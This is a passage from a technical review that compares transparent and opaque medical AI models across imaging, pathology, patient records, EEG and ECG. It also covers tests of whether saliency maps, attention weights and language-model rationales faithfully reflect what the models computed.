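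| LF-CBM (named concepts) | 65.5 | 93.6 | 47.0 | 50.6 | 79.7 |
| PCBM-h (named concepts, side channel) | 77.9 | 97.6 | 60.4 | 67.3 | 80.2 |
| DDxBasis, one layer | 80.0 | 99.0 | 73.3 | 74.7 | 80.2 |
| DDxBasis, all layers | 86.1 | 99.4 | 78.6 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
| Specialised models | 85.3–87.5 | 98.9–99.0 | none | 71.4–75.7 | 82.3–84.4 |

DDxBasis scored highest of the retrained models on every task, averaging 12 points above the linear probe and about 7 above the attentive probe. The two prototype models with a frozen encoder, PNP and PIP-Net, scored below the attentive probe in 8 of 10 results. PIP-Net matched the linear probe on chest X-rays, although it had failed on most CheXpert labels when Wienholt and colleagues ran it with default settings. This is consistent with the earlier failure being a training problem.

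The two models with named concepts, LF-CBM and PCBM-h, used a different encoder, MedSigLIP, which links medical images to text. LF-CBM did badly on bone marrow, where MedSigLIP could recognise only 4 of 30 terms for cell shape. PCBM-h came within 1.1 points of DDxBasis on chest X-rays, but its side channel carried 35–79% of the difference between diagnoses.

Specialised chest models outperform DDxBasis by 1.0 to 3.1 points. The best of them ranks 15.6% of patient pairs in the wrong order, compared with 18.7% for DDxBasis. These models were trained on X-rays or used higher-resolution images, while DDxBasis shrinks each X-ray to 224 × 224 pixels. DDxBasis scores within the range of specialised models for skin lesions and above it for both kinds of stained cells, but each specialised model was tested with its own procedure.

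The results do not isolate the effect of transparency on accuracy, because DDxBasis uses twelve layers and the texture of each region, which is more information than the ordinary probes use. The main results do not include an opaque classifier given the same 144 region summaries, which might score higher still.

### Why reading every layer helps

Different layers of the encoder make different mistakes. On skin images, layers at least four apart shared only 37% of their errors, and at least one layer was right for 95.9% of the test images. When one layer scores the wrong diagnosis slightly higher and others score the right one much higher, adding their logits corrects the error. The sum beat the best single layer by 6.1 points on skin lesions and 1.1 on chest X-rays.

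The number of layers does not explain the whole gain, because a vote among twelve linear probes, one per layer, reached only 76.8% on skin. More elaborate ways of combining the layers didn't help. Learned weights for the layers gave 85.6%, and merging their features before classifying gave 75.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on small medical datasets. A plain sum also keeps each layer's contribution separate, so the most accurate method here was also the easiest to interpret.

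### Whether the axes have a medical meaning

After training, the software names the poles by comparing images with a list of clinical terms. To check the skin axes, Huang and colleagues used 2,590 images on which dermatologists had marked structures such as pigment networks. A lesion's positions on the six axes predicted these structures with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the diagnosis alone. The axes capture some, but far from all, of what dermatologists look for. No clinician has yet checked the names without knowing what the model predicted, and an axis may mix several clinical properties.

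The axes did help find shortcuts. Huang and colleagues drew a green dot on 90% of the melanomas in the training set and 5% of the other lesions. When they moved the dot to other lesions in the test set, accuracy fell by 25.1 points. One pole of one axis accounted for 83% of the dot's evidence for melanoma, and removing that axis raised accuracy from 58.1% to 78.0%.

On chest X-rays, one axis correlated with the direction of the beam. Technicians take front-to-back films at the bedside of sicker patients, so beam direction is associated with disease. The model's AUROC was 0.88 on cases where this association suggested the right answer and 0.66 where it suggested the wrong one. Exact explanations made the shortcut visible but did not stop the model from learning it.

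### Named concepts on pathology slides

*SI-MIL* (2023) is the forerunner for pathology slides. It uses an opaque attention network to select important patches and a transparent branch to classify the slide from measured properties, such as the shape of cell nuclei. Researchers had to design the 205 properties by hand, and the software that measures them sometimes misidentifies nuclei.

*Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* presents Concept MIL, a model that uses phrases instead of measurements as its concepts. A language model generated a list of tumour tissue features, and a pathologist edited it. CONCH, a frozen encoder trained on pathology images and captions, turns both image patches and phrases into embeddings. The similarity between a patch's embedding and a phrase's embedding is the patch's score for that concept. An opaque branch of the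 model selects 20 patches, and the diagnosis is a weighted sum of their concept scores.

*Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (Sun, van Midden and colleagues, 2025) proposed ProtoMIL, a model whose concepts are found first and named later. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each patch's embedding of 512 numbers as 2,048 numbers and then rebuilds the original from them. A penalty keeps most of the new numbers at zero, which encourages each one to stand for a single feature. On average, ten were active in a patch, and only 74 were ever active in 7.7 million patches. A pathologist named each of the 74 from the ten patches that activated it most strongly. ProtoMIL then applies attention pooling and one weighted sum, so its logit splits into a contribution from each concept.

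Both studies used CONCH for every model. The table gives AUROCs for finding cancer in lymph nodes (Camelyon16) and prostate tissue (PANDA). CLAM is a widely used variant of attention pooling.

| Model | Concept MIL study, Camelyon16 | Concept MIL study, PANDA | ProtoMIL study, Camelyon16 | ProtoMIL study, PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 0.929 | 0.972 | 0.908 | 0.953 |
| CLAM | 0.978 | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.979 |
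| TransMIL | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.977 |
| Additive MIL | 0.856 | 0.971 | 0.883 | 0.958 |
| The concept model | 0.916 | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.970 |

Both papers describe their model as matching the state of the art. The claim is reasonable for PANDA, where the concept models score less than 0.01 below the best opaque model. On Camelyon16 they score 0.062 and 0.048 below CLAM, but that test set is small, and ordinary attention pooling scored 0.021 higher in one study than in the other on the same slides.

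Concept MIL's opaque branch is a closer comparison. Trained alone, it scored 0.970 on Camelyon16 and 0.979 on PANDA, so the readable version scored 0.054 and 0.002 lower, respectively. The concept branch trained alone reached 0.955 on PANDA but only 0.688 on Camelyon16. Because the tumours on Camelyon16 are so small, much of the task is probably choosing the patches, and the concepts do not explain that choice.

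The evidence that the concept names are right is mixed. CONCH gave patches of fat cells high scores for "fibrous tissue", and the researchers had a pathologist remove concepts with such mismatches. They then asked three pathologists to pick the five most important concepts for each of 20 slides. On Camelyon16, 38–55% of the model's top five matched a pathologist's, compared with 60–65% between pathologists. On PANDA, the figures were 25–45% and 48–50%, respectively. Picking five of the 14 PANDA concepts at random would give 36% on average, the same as the model's average. Some concepts explain little even when correct. For example, "tumor cells" nearly restates the diagnosis.

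A pathologist judged that 75% of the concepts ProtoMIL found on Camelyon16 and 86% of those it found on PANDA captured a single feature. Other concepts represented ink or blurred tissue. On PANDA, three of the ten concepts that contributed most had no diagnostic meaning. After Sun and colleagues switched off the unwanted concepts and retrained the model, its AUROC fell by only 0.005 on Camelyon16 and 0.006 on PANDA. They did not test whether the cleaned model works better on slides from other hospitals.

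### Language models that write out their reasons

General language models offer a different kind of explanation by describing their reasoning in words. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, introduced Microsoft's MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one challenges the leading diagnosis, one limits costs and one checks the work. The system starts with a few sentences about a patient and must request any further information. With OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed up to 85.5% of hard published cases correctly, compared with 78.6% for o3 alone, so most of its accuracy came from the underlying model.

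In October 2026 Microsoft published a larger comparison with doctors in *Science*, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. All the cases were simulations, and the physicians worked alone, without specialist teams. The system's score in the 2025 version does not measure how well it reads scans, because it received test results in words.

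A doctor can read the panel's debate, but that does not make the design transparent. In DDxBasis, the displayed numbers are the calculation, so removing an axis changes the result by exactly the amount shown. A written rationale is another output of an opaque network. The network takes its own earlier text as input while it writes, so the text can influence the answer, but the answer also depends on internal values that may not appear in the text. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that asking a model to explain itself cannot guarantee that the explanation is the true reason for its answer.

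Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026), in *MedProb*, measured how much information a model's written answers can leave out. They froze models that answer questions about medical images and trained linear probes on their internal states. Gemma-4B's written answers were right 57% of the time, while a probe on the same model was right 79% of the time. The probe learned from up to 1,000 labelled examples, whereas the model answered without any, which may explain part of the gap. Changing the position of the correct option also shifted written accuracy by up to 10 points, an influence unlikely to appear in a medical rationale.

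Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested the rationales by editing medical exam questions. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across eleven models with visible reasoning, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning, which never mentioned the new detail. Damaging or omitting the written reasoning hardly affected accuracy.

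An unchanged answer may still be right. Two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so a rationale could sometimes be sound without taking the edit into account. Xu and colleagues left the question in view when they damaged the reasoning, so the model could solve it again. The rate varied from 26% to 96% between models and was 51% for one trained for step-by-step reasoning. The open models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to the much stronger models now in use.

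*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a smaller experiment by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted reasoning steps one at a time. Only about 10% of the deletions affected the answer. This test would miss steps that repeat one another, so the share of steps that matter may be higher.

Accuracy does not show which rationales to trust either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that the reasons given for correct clinical answers often influenced the answer less than those given for wrong ones, and that matching answers can come from different reasoning. Agreement among MAI-DxO's five doctors, all played by the same model, is therefore weak evidence that their stated reasons produced the diagnosis.

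## Comparisons on patient records and physiological signals

The image classifiers in the earlier comparisons kept an opaque encoder because a doctor cannot interpret a single pixel. Patient records contain named values that a clinician already understands, such as an age of 82 or a respiration rate of 35, so a model built on them can be readable from input to output.

Raw physiological signals are more like images. A standard ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, is a list of tens of thousands of voltages. Starting the recording a tenth of a second later changes nearly every number but not the diagnosis. Models for raw signals therefore usually need an encoder, and developers can make only the later steps readable.

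### Additive models with pairwise terms

A logistic regression gives each variable one weight, so its score can only rise or fall at a constant rate with age. A generalised additive model replaces the weight with a curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, also added terms for pairs of variables:

log-odds = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each f_j is a curve that a clinician can read as a graph, and each f_ij is a heat map. The software first fits the curves, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the best few.

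Caruana and colleagues used this method to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The model had 46 variables and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of variables. Its age curve subtracts 0.27 from the log-odds of death for patients under 50 and adds 0.35 at age 86. Ignoring the pair terms, the odds of death are therefore about 1.9 times as high at 86 as under 50.

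They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 variables and training data from 195,901 patients. The table gives AUROCs. LogitBoost, like a random forest, is an opaque combination of many decision trees.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
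| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairwise interactions had the highest AUROC on pneumonia and was within 0.0002 of the best on readmission. The pneumonia test set had 4,352 patients, of whom about 470 probably died, so a standard formula gives each AUROC a 95% margin of error of about ±0.02. The test set is too small to rank the models reliably, but the results give no sign that the additive model lost accuracy.

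The comparison with neural networks is weaker. Caruana and colleagues did not train one, but they report that a neural network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data in the 1990s. That would put it at about 0.86, level with the additive model. The neural network had its largest lead on a second pneumonia dataset, where it scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. They give no result for an additive model on that dataset.

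### The rule that asthma lowers risk

The 1990s neural network was never used on patients because of a pattern researchers found in a less accurate model from the same project. That model learned readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A model that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent high-risk patients home.

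The researchers assumed the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they could not tell what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, but the error is easy to see on its graphs, and an expert can set the term to zero or redraw it. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is the same. According to an AAAS abstract for a talk about this work, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old network had probably learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rule-based system had no rule for it.

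This kind of error does not lower test accuracy, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. Correcting the term would probably make the model safer but lower its AUROC. Part of an opaque model's lead may come from such patterns, as with the chest drains in X-rays.

Readable terms are also less useful when a model has thousands of them. The readmission model has 4,456, too many for anyone to check. Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by their effect on one patient's prediction, and estimate that fewer than 100 usually matter. That explains the single prediction, but a faulty term that affects few patients could go unnoticed.

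### RETAIN and the order of visits

An additive model takes a fixed list of variables, whereas a medical record is a sequence of visits. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN*, a model that uses the order of the visits and still computes how much each recorded event contributed to the prediction.

Let x_j list the diagnoses, drugs and procedures recorded at visit j, with 1 for each code present and 0 for the rest. Each code k has a learned embedding e_k, and the visit's embedding v_j is the sum of the embeddings of its codes. Two recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step while updating a running summary, go through the visits from the latest to the earliest. One produces a softmax weight α_j for each visit. The other produces a list β_j that scales each number in the visit's embedding. The prediction is

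logit = b + wᵀ(α₁(β₁ ⊙ v₁) + … + α_T(β_T ⊙ v_T))

Because v_j is a plain sum over codes, the logit splits into one contribution per code and visit:

contribution of code k at visit j = α_j wᵀ(β_j ⊙ e_k) x_jk

The β values work like the gates in gated attention, except that they come from a tanh and run from −1 to 1, so they can reverse a feature's effect as well as weaken it. For example, suppose an invented code for heart valve disease has e = (1, 0.5) and w = (2, 1). At a recent visit with α = 0.7 and β = (0.9, −0.4), it contributes 0.7 × (1.8 − 0.2) = 1.12. At an old visit with α = 0.1 and β = (0.5, 0.2), it contributes 0.11.

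Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on predicting heart failure from the previous 18 months of records, using data from 3,884 patients who developed the disease and 28,903 who did not.

| Model | Input | AUROC (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Counts of codes | 0.7900 ± 0.0111 |
| Small neural network | Counts of codes | 0.8256 ± 0.0096 |
| Recurrent network | Visits in order | 0.8706 ± 0.0080 |
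| RETAIN | Visits in order | 0.8705 ± 0.0081 |

RETAIN and the standard recurrent network performed practically the same. Logistic regression, the traditional transparent model, ranked 21% of patient pairs in the wrong order, compared with 13% for the other two. It did worse partly because it ignores the order of visits, since the small neural network also used counts and scored 0.045 lower than the recurrent one. Choi and colleagues did not test an additive model with curves, which might have closed some of the remaining gap.

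The contributions add up exactly to the logit, but only with α and β held fixed. Both come from opaque networks that process the whole record, so a doctor can see how much each event counted but not why. When Choi and colleagues reversed the order of one patient's visits, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%. The codes and their embeddings were the same, so the whole change came through α and β.

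In another test, the researchers added two heart drugs to the record, and the predicted risk fell to 21.7%. They suggest that proper medication can reduce a patient's risk. The drugs may help, but the model learned only that they are associated with lower risk. The asthma rule shows how misleading such an association can be.

### Sixteen transparent methods on 216 datasets

Researchers have since developed many other transparent methods for tabular data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods on regression, using 137 datasets, and seven on binary classification, using 79, all from a public collection of real-world data. They tuned each method separately for each dataset, with up to 50 trials, and limited decision trees to a depth of six so that people could still read them.

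Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models of the kind Caruana and colleagues used, did best overall. They had a clear lead in predicting numbers, ahead of symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom, especially when the true relationship was not linear. The boosting machines did worse on datasets with many variables and few cases, which are common in medicine.

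The boosting machines were only slightly ahead on two-class problems, which include most diagnoses. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the variables are independent within each class, did poorly, and the remaining methods' results overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable ranking. They also could not predict from a dataset's properties which method would win. Trees built by an optimal search were much smaller than ordinary ones but slightly less accurate, so these results do not suggest that a better search would make trees more accurate.

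The benchmark had no opaque baseline, so it can help a hospital choose among transparent methods but can't show how much accuracy any of them loses. Billa and colleagues cite a narrower comparison by Kruschel and colleagues (2025) as strong evidence against a trade-off, but did not test the claim themselves. The benchmark data also differ from hospital records, because most of the datasets had no missing values. In the pneumonia data, by contrast, 91% of patients had no recorded heart rate, apparently because staff left out normal values, so a missing value was informative.

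### A prototype model for brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care units use it to find seizures and related patterns that can harm the brain. Barnett, Guo and colleagues built a prototype network for this task, ProtoPMed-EEG, and described it in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022). Some of them had worked on IAIA-BL, the prototype model for mammograms.

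The network compares a 50-second recording with stored recordings from other patients and sorts it into one of six classes: seizure, four repetitive patterns and "other". Many recordings fall between two classes, so some prototypes represent a mixture of two, which earlier prototype networks did not allow. The training and test data came from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital.

ProtoPMed-EEG's AUROC was 0.87 for seizures and ranged from 0.80 for "other" to 0.96 for one of the repetitive patterns. Barnett and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed SPaRCNet, the leading opaque model for the task. However, they started from SPaRCNet's weights and trained further, so some of ProtoPMed-EEG's lead may come from the extra training instead of the prototypes. A matched comparison would give SPaRCNet the same extra training with an ordinary last layer.

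The transparent model's average AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85 on 1,500 recordings from another Boston hospital. The two sets differ in several ways, including the share of recordings classed as "other", which was 60% in the new set and 22% in the original. Barnett and colleagues give no external result for SPaRCNet, so it is unclear whether its AUROC would have fallen more or less.

Guo's 2026 dissertation describes a case-based EEG model for intensive care as performing at expert level. Matching experts is a different standard from matching an opaque model, and a fairly low one here, because two experts chose the same class for only 52% of recordings on average in Barnett and colleagues' data.

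The model also shares a weakness with prototype networks for images. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a doctor still has to infer how much the height of the waves, or the distance between them, counted towards a match.

### Prototypes for heart recordings

*ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) learns 1,000 ECG prototypes without diagnostic labels by training the network to respond alike to two ECGs from the same patient. For a new task, it measures how much more strongly each prototype responds to ECGs with a given diagnosis than to those without it, and assigns 14 prototypes to each diagnosis. It then projects the prototypes onto real ECGs, as ProtoPNet does with image patches, and fits a logistic regression to the similarity scores.

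Developers can leave the encoder and prototypes frozen or fine-tune them on the labelled data. The table compares both versions with a prototype model trained from scratch on the labels. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the diagnoses in each dataset.

| Dataset (task) | ProtoSSL, fine-tuned | ProtoSSL, frozen | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL (ECG findings) | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.900 |
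| CinC Georgia (ECG findings) | 0.883 | 0.845 | 0.862 |
| CODE-15% (ECG findings, outcomes) | 0.966 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| EchoNext (structural heart disease) | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG (diagnoses, outcomes) | 0.813 | 0.806 | 0.805 |
| ZZU pECG (children's heart conditions) | 0.815 | 0.776 | 0.790 |

The fine-tuned version scored highest on all six datasets, beating the version trained from scratch by 0.004 to 0.025. These figures show which way of learning prototypes works best, but not how much accuracy is lost by using prototypes. Song and colleagues also trained an opaque classifier with the same encoder, but they treat that comparison as context and report it in a supplement.

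A more accurate model can have less convincing prototypes. Seven final-year medical students judged prototypes from two of the models on 20 PTB-XL cases that both had classified correctly. They rated 91.4% of the frozen ProtoSSL prototypes as good examples of the diagnosis, compared with 66.4% for the model trained from scratch, even though that model had the higher AUROC. The p-value was 0.0156, the smallest this test can give with seven people, so every student must have favoured ProtoSSL.

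Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels selects patterns that help classification but look less typical to a person. Fine-tuning also uses labels, so it may have made the patterns in the most accurate model in the table look less typical. The students did not rate that fine-tuned model.

### Why pooled ranges cannot settle the question

When few studies test both kinds of model on the same patients, reviewers may compare results across studies. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Management of Spasticity*, reviewed 22 studies of spasticity, an involuntary tightening of muscles after damage to the brain or spinal cord. Most of the models graded its severity from sensor readings of muscle activity or movement. Accuracy was 74–96% in the studies with interpretable models and 87–95% in those with opaque ones. Cao and colleagues conclude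 that high performance does not require an opaque model, but note that differences between the studies limit direct comparison.

The ends of the two ranges come from very different studies:

| | Accuracy | Model | Task | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, lowest | 74% | Decision tree, 1998 | Lower or higher severity | 98 |
| Interpretable, highest | 96% | Fuzzy rules, 2017 | Spastic or healthy | 24 |
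| Opaque, lowest | 87% | Boosted trees, 2026 | Severity grade, 1 to 3 | 11 |
| Opaque, highest | 95% | Random forest, 2020 | Severity grade, 0 to 4 | 48 |

The highest score for an interpretable model comes from a study that distinguished 8 patients from 16 healthy people, a task that is usually easier than grading severity. Its reported sensitivity of 100% and specificity of 94% match one error in 24 people. The 95% confidence interval for 23 correct out of 24 runs from 79% to almost 100%. The review lists no cross-validation for this study, so the model may have been tested on the same people it was trained on. The lowest score for an interpretable model is from 1998 and may reflect the methods and sensors of the time.

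The review's categories are also loose. It counts k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a patient by the most similar earlier cases, as interpretable but with "limited transparency". It also places a result from support vector regression in the interpretable group, although it counts that method as opaque in another study.

Even if the categories were clearly separated, comparing accuracy ranges from separate studies could hide a real loss of accuracy from using transparent models. Suppose an opaque model is always 5 points more accurate than a transparent one, scoring 95% against 90% on an easy task and 80% against 75% on a hard one. If one team tests only the transparent model on the easy task and another tests only the opaque model on the hard one, the transparent model appears 10 points better. More studies of this kind would not remove the error if researchers tend to choose different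 models for different tasks. None of the 22 studies included external validation, and Cao and colleagues rated all of them at high risk of bias.

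## Tests of whether an explanation reflects what the model did

Many of the explanation scores in the matched comparisons measure localisation, the overlap between a highlighted region and the disease as experts mark it. Faithfulness, how well an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction, is a separate property. Wienholt and colleagues, who built MedicalPatchNet, illustrate the difference with a thought experiment in which every film with a fracture in a collection carries the marker "R" and every film without one carries "L". A network could then detect fractures in that collection perfectly from the marker alone.

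Suppose one explanation method highlights the marker and another highlights bones at random. The marker map is completely faithful, but it never highlights a fracture, so its localisation score is zero. The random map sometimes overlaps a fracture and scores higher. A radiologist would probably also find the random map more convincing, because it highlights bones, where a radiologist would look.

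Innani, You and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They use "causal validity" for whether changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and "causability" for whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically meaningful understanding. A model can have either without the other, and they argue that clinical trust requires both. *Saliency-Bench* (2023), a collection of tests for saliency maps, also scores faithfulness separately from agreement with human annotations.

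Researchers mainly use three kinds of faithfulness test:

- Randomisation replaces the trained weights with random numbers and produces the map again. A map that hardly changes cannot depend on what the model learned. A map that does change may still be wrong.
- Deletion removes regions from the image in order of their supposed importance and records the model's confidence after each step. Confidence should fall quickly if the order is right. Insertion starts from an empty image and restores the regions in the same order. Both tests show the model images unlike any it was trained on.
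- Synthetic data follows a rule that the researchers wrote, so they know which parts of each case count for or against the label. This tests agreement with the rule, which amounts to faithfulness only if the model learned the rule.

### Grad-CAM and the early tests of saliency maps

Grad-CAM, the most common post hoc method for medical images, works on the grid of numbers that the encoder outputs. Let A_c(i, j) be the value of number c in cell (i, j), and let s be the score for the disease. For a 7 × 7 grid, Grad-CAM computes

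g_c = (1/49) Σ ∂s/∂A_c(i, j)

H(i, j) = max(0, Σ g_c A_c(i, j))

The derivative ∂s/∂A_c(i, j) is the rate at which the score s rises as A_c(i, j) rises. The first line averages this derivative over the 49 cells, and the second uses the averages as weights to compute a brightness H for each cell. The software then enlarges the grid to cover the film.

In DenseNet-121, the score is a weighted sum of averages, so the derivative is w_c/49 in every cell. H(i, j) is therefore the cell's contribution to the logit, with negative contributions set to zero. This makes Grad-CAM exact for the network's last steps. However, the map omits evidence against the disease, and a bright cell's value may depend on tissue far outside its borders. In a network with several nonlinear layers after the encoder, the derivatives vary from image to image and the map is only an approximation.

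Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). When they randomised the network's weights or trained it on shuffled labels, some popular methods still produced much the same map. Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation, the post hoc method that Djoumessi and colleagues compared with their BagNet, was among the methods that failed.

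Saporta and colleagues compared post hoc maps with radiologists' outlines of ten chest findings in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), and the maps matched the outlines less well than a radiologist did. Wienholt and colleagues point out that this tested localisation. The same caution applies to newer results, such as those in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), where the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Grad-CAM is nearly exact for a standard DenseNet-121, so many of its misses with that network probably mean that the network used other evidence, or that the brightest cell in the map used information from the area around it.

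### How deletion tests can mislead

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, examined the deletion test. They used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant", and tested it on 116 scans. They deleted patches by painting them black, painting them white, filling them with the lowest intensity in the image, or making the network's attention layers skip them. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where a lower value should mean a more faithful map. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that does not average the gradients.

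| Order of deletion | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best method beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random. When the network skips the patches instead, the best methods lead by 0.176. The values in the black column are all close to 1/3, the average confidence expected when the model can no longer tell the three classes apart. A few black squares anywhere in the scan probably ruin the prediction, so their order hardly matters. Innani and colleagues warn of the same problem on pathology slides, where a blank patch resembles no real tissue.

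The choice of methods to compare also matters. Grad-CAM explains one class at a time, whereas a plain attention map is the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM over the three classes to remove this advantage, its area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.407 of the last layer's attention weights. The appearance of the maps did not predict these results. In a malignant example, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse, yet Grad-CAM did best or nearly best in the tests.

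The classifier was right on only 57% of scans, so the ranking of methods may differ for a more accurate model. The effect of black patches is a wider concern, because many published deletion tests fill the deleted areas with a fixed colour.

### The dispute over attention

The debate over whether attention weights explain a prediction began with models that read text. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights often disagree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights can give nearly the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted words in order of attention and found that the weights often did not identify the most influential words. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model's own weights are not meaningless just because other weights would also work, and that whether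 attention explains a prediction depends on what one requires of an explanation.

Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026) respond to these doubts with a significance test for pathology slides in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*. For each highly attended patch, their software finds similar patches of normal tissue, picks a typical one and tests whether the two differ. The p-value accounts for the software having chosen both patches after seeing the data. A low p-value is evidence that the patch is unusual, but it does not show that the patch affected the diagnosis, since a patch can also be unusual because of a fold in the tissue.

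### Attention tested against known evidence

Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, tested attention directly and proposed an alternative based on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards from the model's output, dividing each unit's share of it among that unit's inputs in proportion to their contributions, until every patch has a positive or negative share. Hense and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed during this calculation. If only one weighted sum follows the pooling step, a patch's share is its attention weight times its evidence.

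They first used bags of handwritten digits with three different rules:

- In "four bags", the label depends on whether the bag contains an 8, a 9, both or neither.
- In "for and against", the digits 4, 6 and 8 count for the label and 5, 7 and 9 against it. The bag is positive if it contains more different digits of the positive kind.
- In "adjacent pairs", the bag is positive if it contains two consecutive digits from 0 to 4, so a 2 matters only beside a 1 or a 3.

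Each explanation score below is the average of two areas under the precision–recall curve, one for finding the digits that support the label and one for finding those that count against it.

| | Four bags | For and against | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention model, AUROC | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Explained by random scores | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Explained by attention weights | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
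| Explained by LRP | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Additive model, AUROC | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Explained by its own contributions | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Attention barely improved on random scores in two of the three tasks. Much of this failure arises because attention scores have no sign, so they can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) repeated the "four bags" task and found that attention scored 0.868 when it had to locate only the supporting digits, but 0.531 when it also had to identify the opposing ones.

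The additive model's AUROC was 0.08 lower than the attention model's when the rule required counting different digits and 0.11 lower when it required adjacent pairs. These losses are expected because the additive model cannot let one item's effect depend on another's embedding. Its contributions add up exactly to its logit, but they matched the true evidence less well than LRP did. This can happen because even a faithful explanation will not match the rule if the model learned the rule imperfectly.

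Nobody knows the true evidence on real slides, so Hense and colleagues took correctly classified slides and removed patches, starting with the patches ranked most important. The table gives the area under the curve of an attention model's predicted probability as patches are removed. A lower value means a more faithful ranking. HPV is a virus that causes some head and neck cancers, and TP53 is a gene that is often mutated in lung cancer.

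| | Cancer in lymph nodes | Lung cancer type | HPV infection | TP53 mutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's AUROC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Random order | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| By attention | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| By each patch's prediction on its own | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| By LRP | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

For HPV, removing the most attended patches had little more effect than removing random patches, and the difference was not statistically significant. LRP gave the best ranking on all four tasks, and did so again when Hense and colleagues repeated the test with TransMIL.

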